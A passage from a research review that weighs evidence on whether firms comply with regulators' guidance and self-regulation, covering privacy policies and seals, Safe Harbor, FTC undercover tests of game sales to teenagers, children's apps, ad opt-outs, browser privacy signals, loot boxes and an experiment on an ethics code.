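The firms had at most 18 months to respond to the final guidelines before June 2013, when she collected most of the policies. Some may have responded earlier to a draft that had been circulating since 2010, but leaving out policies last revised in 2010 or 2011 did not change her conclusions. Some of what the FTC asked for in 2012, such as building privacy into new products, also need not appear in a privacy policy. The result is therefore good evidence against a quick, widespread change in the text of the policies,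 but much weaker evidence about firms' conduct.

### Privacy seals

Privacy seals were supposed to provide the enforcement that guidance lacked and to spare visitors from reading the policy. In the FTC's 2000 survey, sites with a seal were more likely to cover all four practices in their policies, but many still didn't. Of the 27 sites with a seal in the random sample, 52% covered all four, compared with 20% of all sites that collected personal details. However, large sites were more likely both to have a seal and to write a full policy.

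Privacy seals never became very common. In Marotta-Wurgler's sample of 249 policies, 14% named one. The most popular was TRUSTe, which 20 firms named. No adult site named a seal, although these sites had the most protective policies.

The evidence about how certified sites behaved is less favourable than the evidence about what their privacy notices said. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used safety ratings of more than 500,000 leading websites from a service called SiteAdvisor, which rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In the later version of the study, he found that the difference remained among complex commercial sites, so it is not only due to such sites being both riskier and more likely to want a seal.

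TRUSTe replied that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policy, website or practices first. Both accounts could be true, because a certifier can make a site improve its privacy policy without making it safe to visit. Adverse selection could therefore still leave the certified group worse than average. TRUSTe's figures suggest that joining the programme had some effect, but they come from the company that sold the seal.

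Certifiers also had a reason to be lenient, since their income came from annual fees paid by the sites they certified. In 2014, the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe. According to Marotta-Wurgler, the FTC found that the company had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. Visitors who saw the TRUSTe seal in those years could not know whether the site had been checked recently.

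### Safe Harbor

European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, which for many purposes included the United States. In 2000, the US Department of Commerce and European authorities agreed on a solution called Safe Harbor. An American firm could join voluntarily by certifying each year that it followed a set of privacy principles and declaring this in its privacy policy. The FTC could treat a false declaration as deception.

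Safe Harbor was stricter than ordinary guidance. Joining was voluntary, but firms that joined made a specific promise that a regulator could enforce. Compliance was also easy to check, because the agreement set out much of what a member's privacy policy had to contain, and a policy that lacked a required statement was itself evidence of a breach.

Most privacy policies that claimed to follow Safe Harbor failed to meet many of its terms. Of the 261 policies in Marotta-Wurgler's working paper, 56 claimed to follow Safe Harbor, and only 12 of those met at least half of the 19 terms she checked. In the published study of 249 policies, firms that claimed to comply met 30% of the terms on average, with a high of 58%, and firms that made no claim met 18% on average. A firm that claimed to comply therefore met about two more of the 19 terms on average than one that didn't, but still missed about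 13.

The firms that had revised their policies most recently were the most likely to claim that they followed some outside standard. Of the 36 policies last revised in 2013, 24 (67%) named Safe Harbor, a seal or something similar, compared with 27% of the whole sample. The data cover a single point in time, so they cannot prove that such claims were becoming more common. But policies revised after 2012 contained no more of the FTC's new terms than older ones did, so firms appear to have been more willing to claim that they followed a standard than to add the protections. Many policies were incomplete, so these firms did not fully comply even on paper.

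Safe Harbor members had little to fear from the FTC for a long time. It brought no Safe Harbor cases for nearly a decade and then proceeded against seven companies, according to the legal website FindLaw. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) covers six of these cases. The FTC alleged that the companies had let their certifications lapse but still claimed membership, and the proposed settlements simply barred them from making such false claims again. A lapsed certificate is the easiest breach to prove, and none of the six cases tested whether a company with a valid certificate followed the Safe Harbor principles.

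Outsiders found some of the false Safe Harbor claims that led to FTC settlements. Privacy researcher Chris Connolly published a report on such claims in 2008, and the first six settlements followed from it, according to IAPP's *Will the FTC's Recent Safe Harbor Settlements Quench Europe's Thirst*. He filed new complaints in early 2013, and the FTC announced another group of settlements in January 2014. In between, the European Commission questioned whether anyone was enforcing Safe Harbor properly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank. FTC commissioner Julie Brill denied that the new settlements were a response to European pressure.

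By 2016, the FTC had brought 39 Safe Harbor cases, involving fewer than 1% of the more than 4,500 firms that had used the scheme. Brill nevertheless described FTC enforcement as "deeply effective". The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 because it did not adequately protect Europeans' data, particularly from American intelligence agencies.

### Whether FTC cases change what other firms write

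Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that companies study the FTC's settlements with other companies and use them to guide their own privacy practices, much as they would use court decisions. Privacy officers have said something similar in interviews. If this is right, even a few cases could make the FTC's advice far more influential.

Safe Harbor members complied poorly, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind, at least on the text of policies. The evidence is not decisive, because members might have done even worse if the FTC had brought no cases. A better test would follow the same firms over time and look for changes after each case.

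Marotta-Wurgler and Daniel Svirsky designed such a study in 2015, *Who's Afraid of the FTC?* They collected weekly copies of the sample firms' privacy policies from 2009 to 2014 to see whether the policies changed in response to FTC cases. Comparing each firm's policy with its earlier versions would solve the main problem with the test around 2012. Marotta-Wurgler's working paper describes the design but gives no result, so the study is not yet evidence for either side.

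Even a clear change in firms' privacy policies after a case would need careful interpretation, because it might not help users. Firms that had made the same promise as the company in the case might remove it. If they started to keep it instead, their users would benefit but their policies would not change.

Later evidence from Europe suggests that enforcement can affect some features of a privacy policy and not others. In *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair studied the policies of about 64,600 firms around the introduction of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's binding data protection law. The policies became harder to read, but less so in industries where the British data regulator had previously brought more cases. Past enforcement made almost no difference to how much the firms disclosed.

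## What tests of stores, apps and advertisers found

Testers can learn what a firm does without relying on what it writes. FTC staff and university researchers have sent teenagers into shops, recorded the data that apps transmit, and tried to opt out of tracking. They found the largest improvement in shops that sell violent video games.

### Undercover shoppers

American video games carry ratings from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the industry created in 1994 after members of Congress threatened to legislate. An M rating ("Mature") means a game is suitable for people aged 17 and over. A shop can legally sell an M-rated game to a 14-year-old, though doing so would break the shop's own policy if it has one against such sales.

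In September 2000, the FTC reported to Congress that film, music and games companies routinely advertised violent products to children, against their own ratings. It asked the companies to stop, and asked shops and cinemas to turn children away. One speaker at a Senate hearing on the findings complained that the industries' own efforts had "failed to produce adequate or sufficient results" (*Senate Hearing 106-1048*). FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz later recalled that the findings had surprised even company executives (*Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*).

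The FTC then tested shops repeatedly. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds across the country and sent each one to a shop or cinema. A parent drove the teenager there but stayed out of the transaction. The teenager tried to buy an M-rated game, a ticket to an R-rated film, an R-rated DVD or a CD with the music industry's Parental Advisory Label, which warns of explicit lyrics. Afterwards the teenager reported whether the cashier had asked their age, and sent in a receipt for any purchase. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) describes the 2009 survey, which covered 1,250 shops and cinemas and included 250 attempts to buy games.

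| Share of teenagers able to buy | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| R-rated cinema tickets | 46% | 48% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | – | – | 81% | 71% | 47% | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| CDs with a warning label | 85% | 90% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 72% | 64% | 47% |

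The fall in game sales to teenagers between 2006 and 2008 looks larger than it was, because the FTC changed how it chose shops. Until 2006 the teenagers went to the nearest shop. From 2008 the FTC assigned visits according to market share, so nearly all of them were to big chains, which were already stricter. In a separate survey of games shops between October 2005 and January 2006, the FTC found that national retailers sold to 35% of the teenagers and local or regional ones to 63%, for an overall rate of 42%. It is therefore probably fairer to compare the 2008 rate of 20% with 35% than with 42%. That is still a big improvement, and the change of method cannot explain the earlier fall from 85% to 42% or the later fall to 13%.

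The surveys also found that cashiers asked for the teenager's age in 15% of attempts to buy games in 2000 and 80% in 2009. By then, seven of the eight large retailers that the FTC questioned had programmed their tills to prompt cashiers to ask for photo identification whenever they scanned an M-rated game. Most of the eight also belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers twice a year. In the council's November 2008 test, shops refused 80% of children, the same rate the FTC found a few months later.

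These were changes in practice, but they affected only some of the games that children obtained, because a cashier's age check makes no difference when a parent is present. *Brown v. EMA (formerly VSDA v. Schwarzenegger)*, a page by the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, says a parent is present for 83% of children's game purchases and rentals.

### Naming the chains

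By 2008 the FTC was publishing results for each large chain. GameStop sold M-rated games to 6% of the teenagers in that year's survey, while Hollywood Video sold them to 40%. A chain that ranked last might well want to improve before the next survey.

Later results give this idea some support. In December 2009, the FTC named Toys "R" Us as the one games retailer that lagged far behind, having sold to 44% of the teenagers. In the FTC's next survey, run between November 2010 and January 2011, it sold to 10%. But the first figure rests on 18 visits and the second on 31, and the worst performer in one small survey will often do better in the next by chance. Toys "R" Us had also appeared in the published results for 2008, at 27%, and its rate then rose. Across all chains, the rate stayed at 20% in the year after the 2008 list came out.

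DVDs provide a better test, because the FTC named Target and Best Buy in the same report as doing a poor job of keeping R-rated and unrated DVDs from children. Best Buy had sold R-rated DVDs to 59% of the teenagers who tried to buy them in 2009. That fell to 32% in the next survey and to less than a quarter in 2012. Target's rate fell less over the same surveys, from 65% to 61% and then 51%. Yet the FTC reported that in the 2012 survey Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game. Target evidently knew how to stop sales to teenagers, so the bad publicity had not given it enough reason to do so for DVDs.

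### Why games improved more than music

The rates for games and CDs were both 85% in 2000, and the FTC pressed both industries in the same series of reports. By 2012 the rate for games had fallen by 72 percentage points and the rate for CDs by 38. If the FTC's advice had been the only influence, the two rates should have fallen by similar amounts.

One reason for the difference is that the Parental Advisory Label does not specify an age. The music industry declined to adopt rules against marketing labelled CDs to children. Of the seven large music retailers that the FTC questioned for its 2009 report, Kmart and Borders refused to sell labelled CDs to children under 17, Trans World refused to sell them to children under 13, and Wal-Mart did not stock them. The other three had no age limit for cashiers to apply. Some progress was also lost between 2008 and 2009, when the share of teenagers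 able to buy a labelled CD rose from 56% to 72%.

Games retailers also faced a more serious threat of legislation. At least six states passed laws to keep violent or sexually explicit games from minors, most of them in 2005 and 2006. California's law would have fined shops up to $1,000 per sale. Kotaku, a games news site, reported that two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill with $5,000 fines just as the FTC published its 2008 results. The threat model predicts that such pressure would lead shops to start checking ages, and game sales to children did fall fastest between the 2003 and 2006 surveys.

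DVDs complicate this explanation. California's law did not cover films, yet the share of teenagers able to buy an R-rated DVD fell by 51 points between 2003 and 2012, almost as much as the 56-point fall for games. But the rate for games fell sooner, dropping 27 points by 2006 while the rate for DVDs dropped only 10. The same chains often sold both, so they may have built their age checks for games, under threat of a law, and later extended them to films because their tills could already handle the checks.

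The state laws all failed in court. The Entertainment Software Association's *Essential Facts About Video Games and Court Rulings* (2024) lists defeats for Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Louisiana, Oklahoma and California, several of which had to pay the industry's legal costs. Judges found that the laws restricted free speech and that the evidence of harm to children was weak. They also pointed to voluntary ratings as a less restrictive way to protect children. When the US Supreme Court struck down California's law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), the majority held that the rating system already met parents' needs "to a large extent".

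Retailers therefore had two reasons to check ages. Lower sales to children might persuade legislators not to pass a law, and they also helped the industry defeat any law that did pass. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who opposed the California law, thinks the FTC's survey results influenced the majority. If so, they strengthened the case against regulation as well as increasing the pressure on shops.

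The share of teenagers able to buy an M-rated game was 13% in the survey that ended in January 2011, five months before the ruling, and 13% again between April and June 2012, about a year after it. The threat model predicts that shops would gradually have stopped checking, because a state could hardly hope to enforce a law of this kind after the ruling. The result counts against the simplest version of the model, but only somewhat. A year is a short time, and a till prompt costs almost nothing once installed. Shops that abandoned the checks would also have undermined the argument that had just won the case. And courts had been blocking these laws since December 2005, so the threat may have been weak for years before the Supreme Court removed it.

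The retailers' trade body attributed the 2008 results to the industry's investment in enforcement, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. That is compatible with the other explanations, since it leaves open why the industry chose to invest. The FTC could not credibly threaten a rule of its own, and it repeatedly cited free speech as its reason for supporting self-regulation. But it did make a specific request and publish a count of who had complied. Websites never had either for "reasonable" access or security. The surveys cannot separate the effect of these steps from that of the state bills, but it is hard to believe that the shops would have improved so much with neither.

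### Sales that the surveys missed

Some sales moved outside the rules while the shops were improving. In 2009 the FTC checked six retailers' websites and found that all six let a customer buy an M-rated game with a gift card, which a child could buy for cash. Three asked customers to confirm their age, but a child could lie. Most games for mobile phones had no ESRB rating, and three of the five phone companies and app sellers the FTC examined gave no rating information about them.

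Film studios offer a clearer example of a workaround. They released "unrated" DVDs of films rated R or PG-13 in cinemas, sometimes with extra violent or sexual material. The unrated versions outsold the rated ones by as much as eight to one. A shop that refused to sell R-rated DVDs to children could sell these without breaking the letter of its policy, and in 2009 shops sold them to 58% of the teenagers who tried to buy them. The film industry's trade association responded with new disclosure rules but did not require studios to submit the unrated versions for rating.

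### Children's apps

Shops' conduct improved under observation, and in 2012 FTC staff applied a similar idea to mobile apps for children. For the first of two reports titled *Mobile Apps for Kids*, published in February, they looked at the download pages of 400 apps, half from Apple's store and half from Google's. They found almost nothing about data collection on Apple's pages and very little on Google's beyond its standard lists of permissions. Staff asked developers for short, simple disclosures and asked the stores to do more to display them. The report did not establish what data the apps actually collected.

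For the December report, staff took another sample of 400 apps, read the developers' disclosures, then used the apps and recorded what they transmitted. Only 20% of the apps disclosed anything about privacy, while 59% sent a device's identification number to the developer or, more often, to an advertising network or other outside company. Advertising appeared in 58% of the apps, but only 15% disclosed this to parents before download. Links to social networks appeared in 22%, and only 9% disclosed them.

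A device number stays the same from app to app. Only 30 outside companies received data from the 223 apps that shared this number, so one company could connect a child's use of several apps.

The two reports were ten months apart, which gave developers little time to redesign an app. The FTC's *Kids' Apps Disclosures Revisited* (2015) allows a longer comparison. In a new sample of 364 children's apps, 45% had a direct link to a privacy policy on the download page. Disclosure had clearly become more common, even though the 2012 figure counted any privacy information and the 2015 figure counted links to a policy.

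Other things had changed besides the FTC's advice. In February 2012, California's attorney general persuaded six companies that ran app stores, including Apple and Google, to give developers a place to link to a privacy policy. In July 2013, the FTC's amended rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act took effect. It extended the definition of personal information to device numbers that companies use to recognise a child over time and across services, and made developers responsible for data that advertising networks collected through their apps. Any of these changes could have caused the increase, and a developer might have added a link simply because the form now had a box for it.

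The 2015 figures also cover only what developers disclosed. Reyes, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, tested conduct on a much larger scale by running 5,855 popular free children's apps for Android phones and recording the data they sent. They concluded that most were potentially violating the children's privacy law, mainly because of software that developers had taken from advertising and analytics companies. In 19% of the apps, such software collected identifiers or other personal data even though its own terms prohibited its use in children's apps. The sample differs too much from the FTC's to show whether sharing rose or fell after 2012, but it does show that a great deal of sharing continued after five years in which developers had been given advice, a stricter rule and a convenient place to disclose what they were doing.

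### Advertisers and the AdChoices icon

Many of the companies that received data from apps also tracked people across websites. In behavioural advertising, a company records the sites someone visits and uses that record to choose which advertisements to show them. FTC staff published principles for this business in February 2009. According to *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, a commentary by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, staff asked for prominent notices outside the privacy policy and for express consent before companies used sensitive information, such as health or financial details. The principles covered any data a company could reasonably link to a particular person or device, even if the data didn't include a name.

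The group was disappointed by what staff had left out. Most advertising companies stored a person's opt-out in a cookie, so clearing the browser's cookies erased it. Staff only encouraged interested parties to look for something better. They also made no recommendation on other uses of the data. Jon Leibowitz, then a commissioner, nevertheless warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked.

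Trade associations published their own principles five months later. In 2010 they launched a small blue icon, usually next to the word "AdChoices", for companies to place on behavioural advertisements. Clicking it led to an explanation and a way to opt out. The icon was a quick and visible response to the request for notice outside the privacy policy, but opting out still relied on a cookie.

Komanduri, Shay, Norcie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked whether companies did what the associations required. For *AdChoices?* (2011), they examined advertisements on the 100 busiest websites, tried the opt-outs and read the privacy policies of members of the Network Advertising Initiative, an older industry body. Most members met some of the requirements, but the researchers found many breaches two years after the principles appeared. Most of the breaches involved advertisements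 that lacked the required icon.

Leon, Cranshaw, Cranor and colleagues (2012), in *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Privacy Disclosures Communicate to Users?*, showed 1,505 people advertisements with various privacy icons and phrases. Only 12% correctly remembered the phrase afterwards. When they saw it again, most thought that clicking would make more advertisements pop up. More people believed that they could buy advertising space by clicking than understood that they could opt out. The phrase "AdChoices" worked particularly badly. Most participants also thought that opting out would stop all tracking, but a company could stop tailoring its advertisements and still record visits.

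People who did want to opt out had trouble doing so. In *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out* (Leon, Ur, Shay and colleagues, 2012), 45 people tried nine privacy tools in a laboratory, including the industry's opt-out pages. The researchers found serious usability problems with all nine.

These problems may partly explain why so few people opted out. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of advertisements shown in the United States went to users who had opted out through AdChoices. Those advertisements sold for 52% less than ones shown to comparable users who had not opted out. By these figures, the opt-outs cost the industry roughly 0.1% of its revenue from these sales.

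A low opt-out rate is not proof that the programme failed, because some people do not mind behavioural advertising and others dislike it too little to spend time opting out. The rate is also poor evidence that the public was content, since most participants in the Carnegie Mellon study did not know what the icon was for. Because few people opted out, advertisers could give the FTC much of the notice it had asked for without losing much money. If a tenth of users had opted out, it would have cost about 5% of revenue, and the industry might have been less willing to offer the choice.

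### False codes for web browsers

AdChoices depended on people finding and understanding an icon. An earlier system, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), was supposed to spare them that effort by automating notice and choice. Web engineers and companies developed P3P together as a technical standard, not as FTC guidance. A website described its data practices in a code that the browser could read, and the browser compared the code with the user's settings.

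Microsoft built part of P3P into Internet Explorer in 2001. A site could send a "compact policy" with its cookies, using short codes to state what data it collected, why, and who received it. By default, the browser blocked cookies from outside companies, such as advertising networks, if they came with no compact policy or if the codes indicated that the company would use identifiable data without giving people a choice.

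The browser did not check whether a policy was complete or made sense. If an advertising network used personal details for marketing and offered no opt-out, an accurate policy would include the codes for both facts, and the browser would block the cookie. If the network left those codes out, the browser would accept the cookie. A string of meaningless letters also worked, because the browser ignored codes it did not recognise.

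*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor, McDonald and McGuire, 2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. The sites with errors included 21 of the 100 most visited and 134 with a TRUSTe privacy seal. Internet Explorer's default settings let through cookies from 98% of the sites with invalid policies.

Some of the errors were typos, and some site owners probably didn't know what the codes meant. But thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that web pages, including one on Microsoft's own support site, had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. People who copied these policies wanted their cookies to work and had little interest in describing their sites' practices.

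This is a clear case of routing around a requirement, because sites supplied the policy the browser required and carried on as before. Some companies did this almost openly. Google's compact policy was an English sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, followed by a web address for more information. The browser could not interpret the sentence, so it accepted Google's cookies. The FTC could in principle treat a false code as a deceptive statement, but it would be much harder to make that case against a sentence that openly denies being a policy. Microsoft could have closed this loophole by rejecting invalid policies, but that would have broken features on many popular sites and annoyed its own users.

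### Loot boxes

British regulation of loot boxes is a more recent test of whether an industry will follow advice that could reduce its income. A loot box is a video game item that a player buys without knowing what it contains. It may hold a rare weapon or character, or something nearly worthless. Many people therefore compare buying one to gambling, but in Britain most loot boxes fall outside gambling law because players cannot officially exchange the contents for money.

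In July 2022, after reviewing the evidence, the British government decided not to change the Gambling Act. It asked the industry to prevent children from buying loot boxes without a parent's approval and to give all players better information, and it warned that it would consider legislation if the results were not good enough. A year later the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies 12 months to implement them. The principles included telling customers that a game contained loot boxes before they bought or downloaded it, and disclosing the probability of obtaining each item.

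Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies loot boxes, had already tested similar rules by playing the games. In *What Are the Odds?*, Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023) examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain in 2021 and found loot boxes in 77. Apple required developers to disclose the probabilities, but only 64% of the games with loot boxes did so, even though Apple could have removed the others from its store. An earlier test in China, where the law required disclosure, had found a rate of 95.6%. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how much companies fear the government, so the legal duty may not account for the whole difference.

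Warning labels produced a worse result. The ESRB and its European counterpart had introduced a label for games that sell random items, known as loot boxes, and developers on Google's app store could get it by answering a questionnaire. In *Beneath the Label* (2023), Xiao found that 71% of popular games known to contain loot boxes lacked the label on Google's store. The system relied on developers to answer honestly, and apparently nobody checked most of the answers.

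The newest of these tests concerns Ukie's principles, the detailed code that the government's warning had produced. In *Non-compliance with and Non-enforcement of UK Loot Box Industry Self-regulation on the Apple App Store* (2025), Xiao checked high-earning iPhone games over time, including after the 12 months had ended. The games had changed rather little. Most still failed to tell customers about loot boxes before download, and companies that broke the principles faced no effective sanction.

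The threat resembled the one that American games shops had faced, but complying could cost mobile publishers far more. A shop that refuses to sell a game to a 14-year-old loses one sale, and may get it back when a parent comes in. Loot boxes are a main source of income for many mobile games, and a publisher that asked for a parent's consent before each child's purchase could lose that income every day. Many of the publishers were also based abroad and did not belong to Ukie, which had no obvious way to discipline them.

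## What comparisons with and without a law, a code or a letter show

Loot box disclosure in China and Britain can be compared only roughly, because the two countries are so different. Two browser signals allow a closer comparison, because they carried nearly the same request but only one had the force of law. In the 2010s, browsers could send companies a request not to track the user, which companies were free to ignore. California has since required companies to honour a very similar signal.

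### Do Not Track

In December 2010, FTC staff published a preliminary report that backed a browser setting called Do Not Track. Unlike an opt-out stored in a cookie, the setting stayed in the browser, which sent the user's choice to every site by adding a short line, "DNT: 1", to each request. The advertising networks on a page received the line as well as the site itself. It did not block anything, and each company that received it decided what to do.

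Firefox and Internet Explorer offered the Do Not Track setting in 2011. That year the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web, set up a group of browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates to agree on what the signal meant, but they never did. Advocates wanted companies that received the signal to stop collecting data about the user across different sites. Advertising companies were willing to stop using the data to choose advertisements, much as they did under AdChoices, but wanted to keep collecting it.

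In 2012, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's, and said they would not honour it. They also had a financial reason, since a default in a popular browser would have opted out far more people than AdChoices did. The advertising industry's main self-regulatory body left the World Wide Web Consortium's talks on the signal in September 2013, and the consortium closed the working group in January 2019 because too few companies had put its work into practice.

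Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, attribute the low adoption of Do Not Track to the lack of any duty to comply with it. California law required a site only to disclose how it responded to the signal, so a site could obey the law by announcing that it ignored the signal. Members of Congress introduced bills to make the signal binding, but none passed. Under the threat model, firms would then have had little reason to accept an expensive standard. The dispute over defaults is another possible explanation for the low adoption, though a law could have settled that too.

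### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way. The browser adds a line to each request and sets a value that scripts on the page can read. According to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025), Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University proposed it with browser makers, advocacy groups and publishers, including *The New York Times*.

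This time a law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, was already in place. It lets residents forbid businesses to sell their personal information, and a later amendment extends this to sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different sites. California's regulations treat the signal as a valid refusal, so businesses covered by the law must honour it. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required businesses to honour it.

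In August 2022, Zimmeck and his colleagues found that 12% of the websites they tested honoured the signal. Hausladen and colleagues, including Zimmeck, then tested 11,708 sites in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. Their crawler, which appeared to the sites to be in Los Angeles, loaded each site and read its "privacy strings", short codes that show advertising companies whether a visitor has opted out. It then sent the signal, reloaded the site and checked whether the codes had changed. In a trial on 100 sites, its readings matched the researchers' manual checks.

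Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and had at least one privacy string, 44% fully registered the opt-out in December 2023, 43% in February and 45% in April. Each time, 45% or 46% did not register it at all, and the rest had strings that contradicted one another.

The increase from 12% to 44% is probably real, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2022 test covered sites with a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, which the law at that time required. The later tests covered sites with privacy strings, and about two thirds of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had none. In December 2023, the crawler found 1,411 sites that fully registered the opt-out. The team estimated that between 4,465 and 5,929 of the sites had enough Californian visitors for the law to apply. Even if it applied to all 1,411, they would make up only 24% to 32% of the sites it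 covered. (Some of the others may have honoured the signal by means that the crawler could not detect.)

The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate because enforcement had no single starting date. California's attorney general settled a case with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022, partly over its failure to honour the signal. Enforcement of the amended law began in July 2023, but a court postponed enforcement of the new regulations until March 2024. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) tracked how many sites posted a small file declaring that they supported the signal. The number rose from 18 in November 2022 to 56 in July 2023, then stayed level for the rest of the study. Firms may have prepared for the deadline and lost interest once it passed. However, 1,350 sites mentioned the signal in their privacy policies by November 2023, so the file count captures only a small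 part of the response.

The crawls from December 2023 to April 2024 show no clear jump when enforcement of the regulations began, but the last crawl came too soon afterwards to rule out a slower effect. Penalties also remained small. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) lists later enforcement steps, including a joint investigation by California, Colorado and Connecticut in 2025 and a $1.55 million settlement, then the largest under the California law.

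A newer audit by the privacy firm webXray suggests that many sites still do not comply. Most of the popular sites it checked still tracked users after they had opted out, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. In April, CalMatters (2026) reported that webXray had found possible "industrial-scale noncompliance with California requirements". The firm estimated that fines for all the offending sites could run to billions of dollars. But webXray sells its software to lawyers who sue over privacy violations, so it benefits from finding many violations.

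Some sites failed to register opt-outs by mistake. Hausladen and colleagues told Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, that its sites did not register the opt-out on the first visit. Raptive found that its code ran too late and fixed it. The fix covered 192 sites, enough to raise the opt-out rate for one type of privacy string from 15% to 36%. A few large publishers could also lower the figures. One group of 41 newspaper sites did not register the opt-out in December, did so in February and had stopped by April.

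Legal force was not the only difference between the two signals. The California law defines selling and sharing, whereas the Do Not Track group never agreed on a definition of tracking. Global Privacy Control also asks for less, since a site that honours it can still record what its own visitors do. Some publishers had helped to develop it and might have honoured it without a law. And by 2023 many sites had bought software to manage consent under European and Californian law, which made compliance easier. The opt-out rate was 66% to 68% for privacy strings supplied by OneTrust, a large seller of such software, but only 9% to 15% for a new and complicated industry format. (Firms that pay for compliance software may also be more careful to begin with.)

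The law was still responsible for much of the change. Do Not Track had support from browsers, FTC staff and a standards body for years, yet most companies ignored it. Once the law applied, a substantial minority of sites honoured a similar request, although many others broke the law. The amendment also let sites drop the "Do Not Sell" link if they honoured the signal, and as a side effect, nearly a quarter of the busy sites that had displayed the link ended up offering no way to opt out.

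Compliance may become more expensive. In *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of survey participants said they would turn the signal on, but Chrome, the most popular browser, has not offered it as a built-in setting. A 2025 California law will require browsers to offer one from 2027. If even a fraction of the people who said they would use the signal do so, sites will lose far more advertising income by honouring it than they do now. Since January 2026, sites have also had to confirm to users that they have honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026) found in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners confirm this so confusingly that it might be deliberate.

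### An ethics code for software developers

Two signals ten years apart will always differ in several ways. In an experiment, researchers assign the advice at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a code written by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students of software engineering and 105 professional developers, most of them over 40.

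Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The control group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the other group read that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, such as whether to copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home.

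The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group.

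The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. For the test-evading software, the rough 95% range for the code's effect on the share of willing developers runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, which may be more ethical than what they would actually do. The control group had already read about strong ethical standards, so the comparison shows what the code added to a general appeal, not what it would have achieved alone. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people who saw a code made fewer unethical choices.

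Knowing about a real scandal was more clearly associated with the answers. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. But the result fits the idea that developers pay more attention to what happened to another company than to a list of principles.

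The ACM code is addressed to individuals, and nobody in the experiment would check whether they had followed it. A regulator's staff report is addressed to firms, whose lawyers may read it for signs of which practices the regulator will pursue. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI or software principles that a company circulates among its staff than about FTC reports. It still suggests that a firm cannot expect much from giving its developers a regulator's principles and changing nothing else.

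### Letters to website owners

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) measured what firms did rather than what they intended. It examined German websites' use of Google Analytics, a service that records how visitors use a site. Owners could set the service to shorten each visitor's internet address before Google stored it. German regulators considered this compulsory, and a court had recently ruled against an owner who had not done it. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million German sites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics without shortening addresses.

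They selected 4,754 of these sites, run by 4,594 owners, and randomly assigned each owner to receive one of 18 versions of a message or, as a control, no message. The message came by letter or email, from a private citizen, a university's computer science group or another university's law group. It described the fault as a risk to visitors' privacy, as a breach of European data protection law, or as a breach that could lead to a fine. It linked to a website where owners could check whether they had fixed the fault. Owners who had not fixed it after a month received a reminder.

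Within two months, 56.6% of the owners who were sent a message had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Owners were assigned to the groups at random, so the messages almost certainly caused the difference of 47 percentage points. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again.

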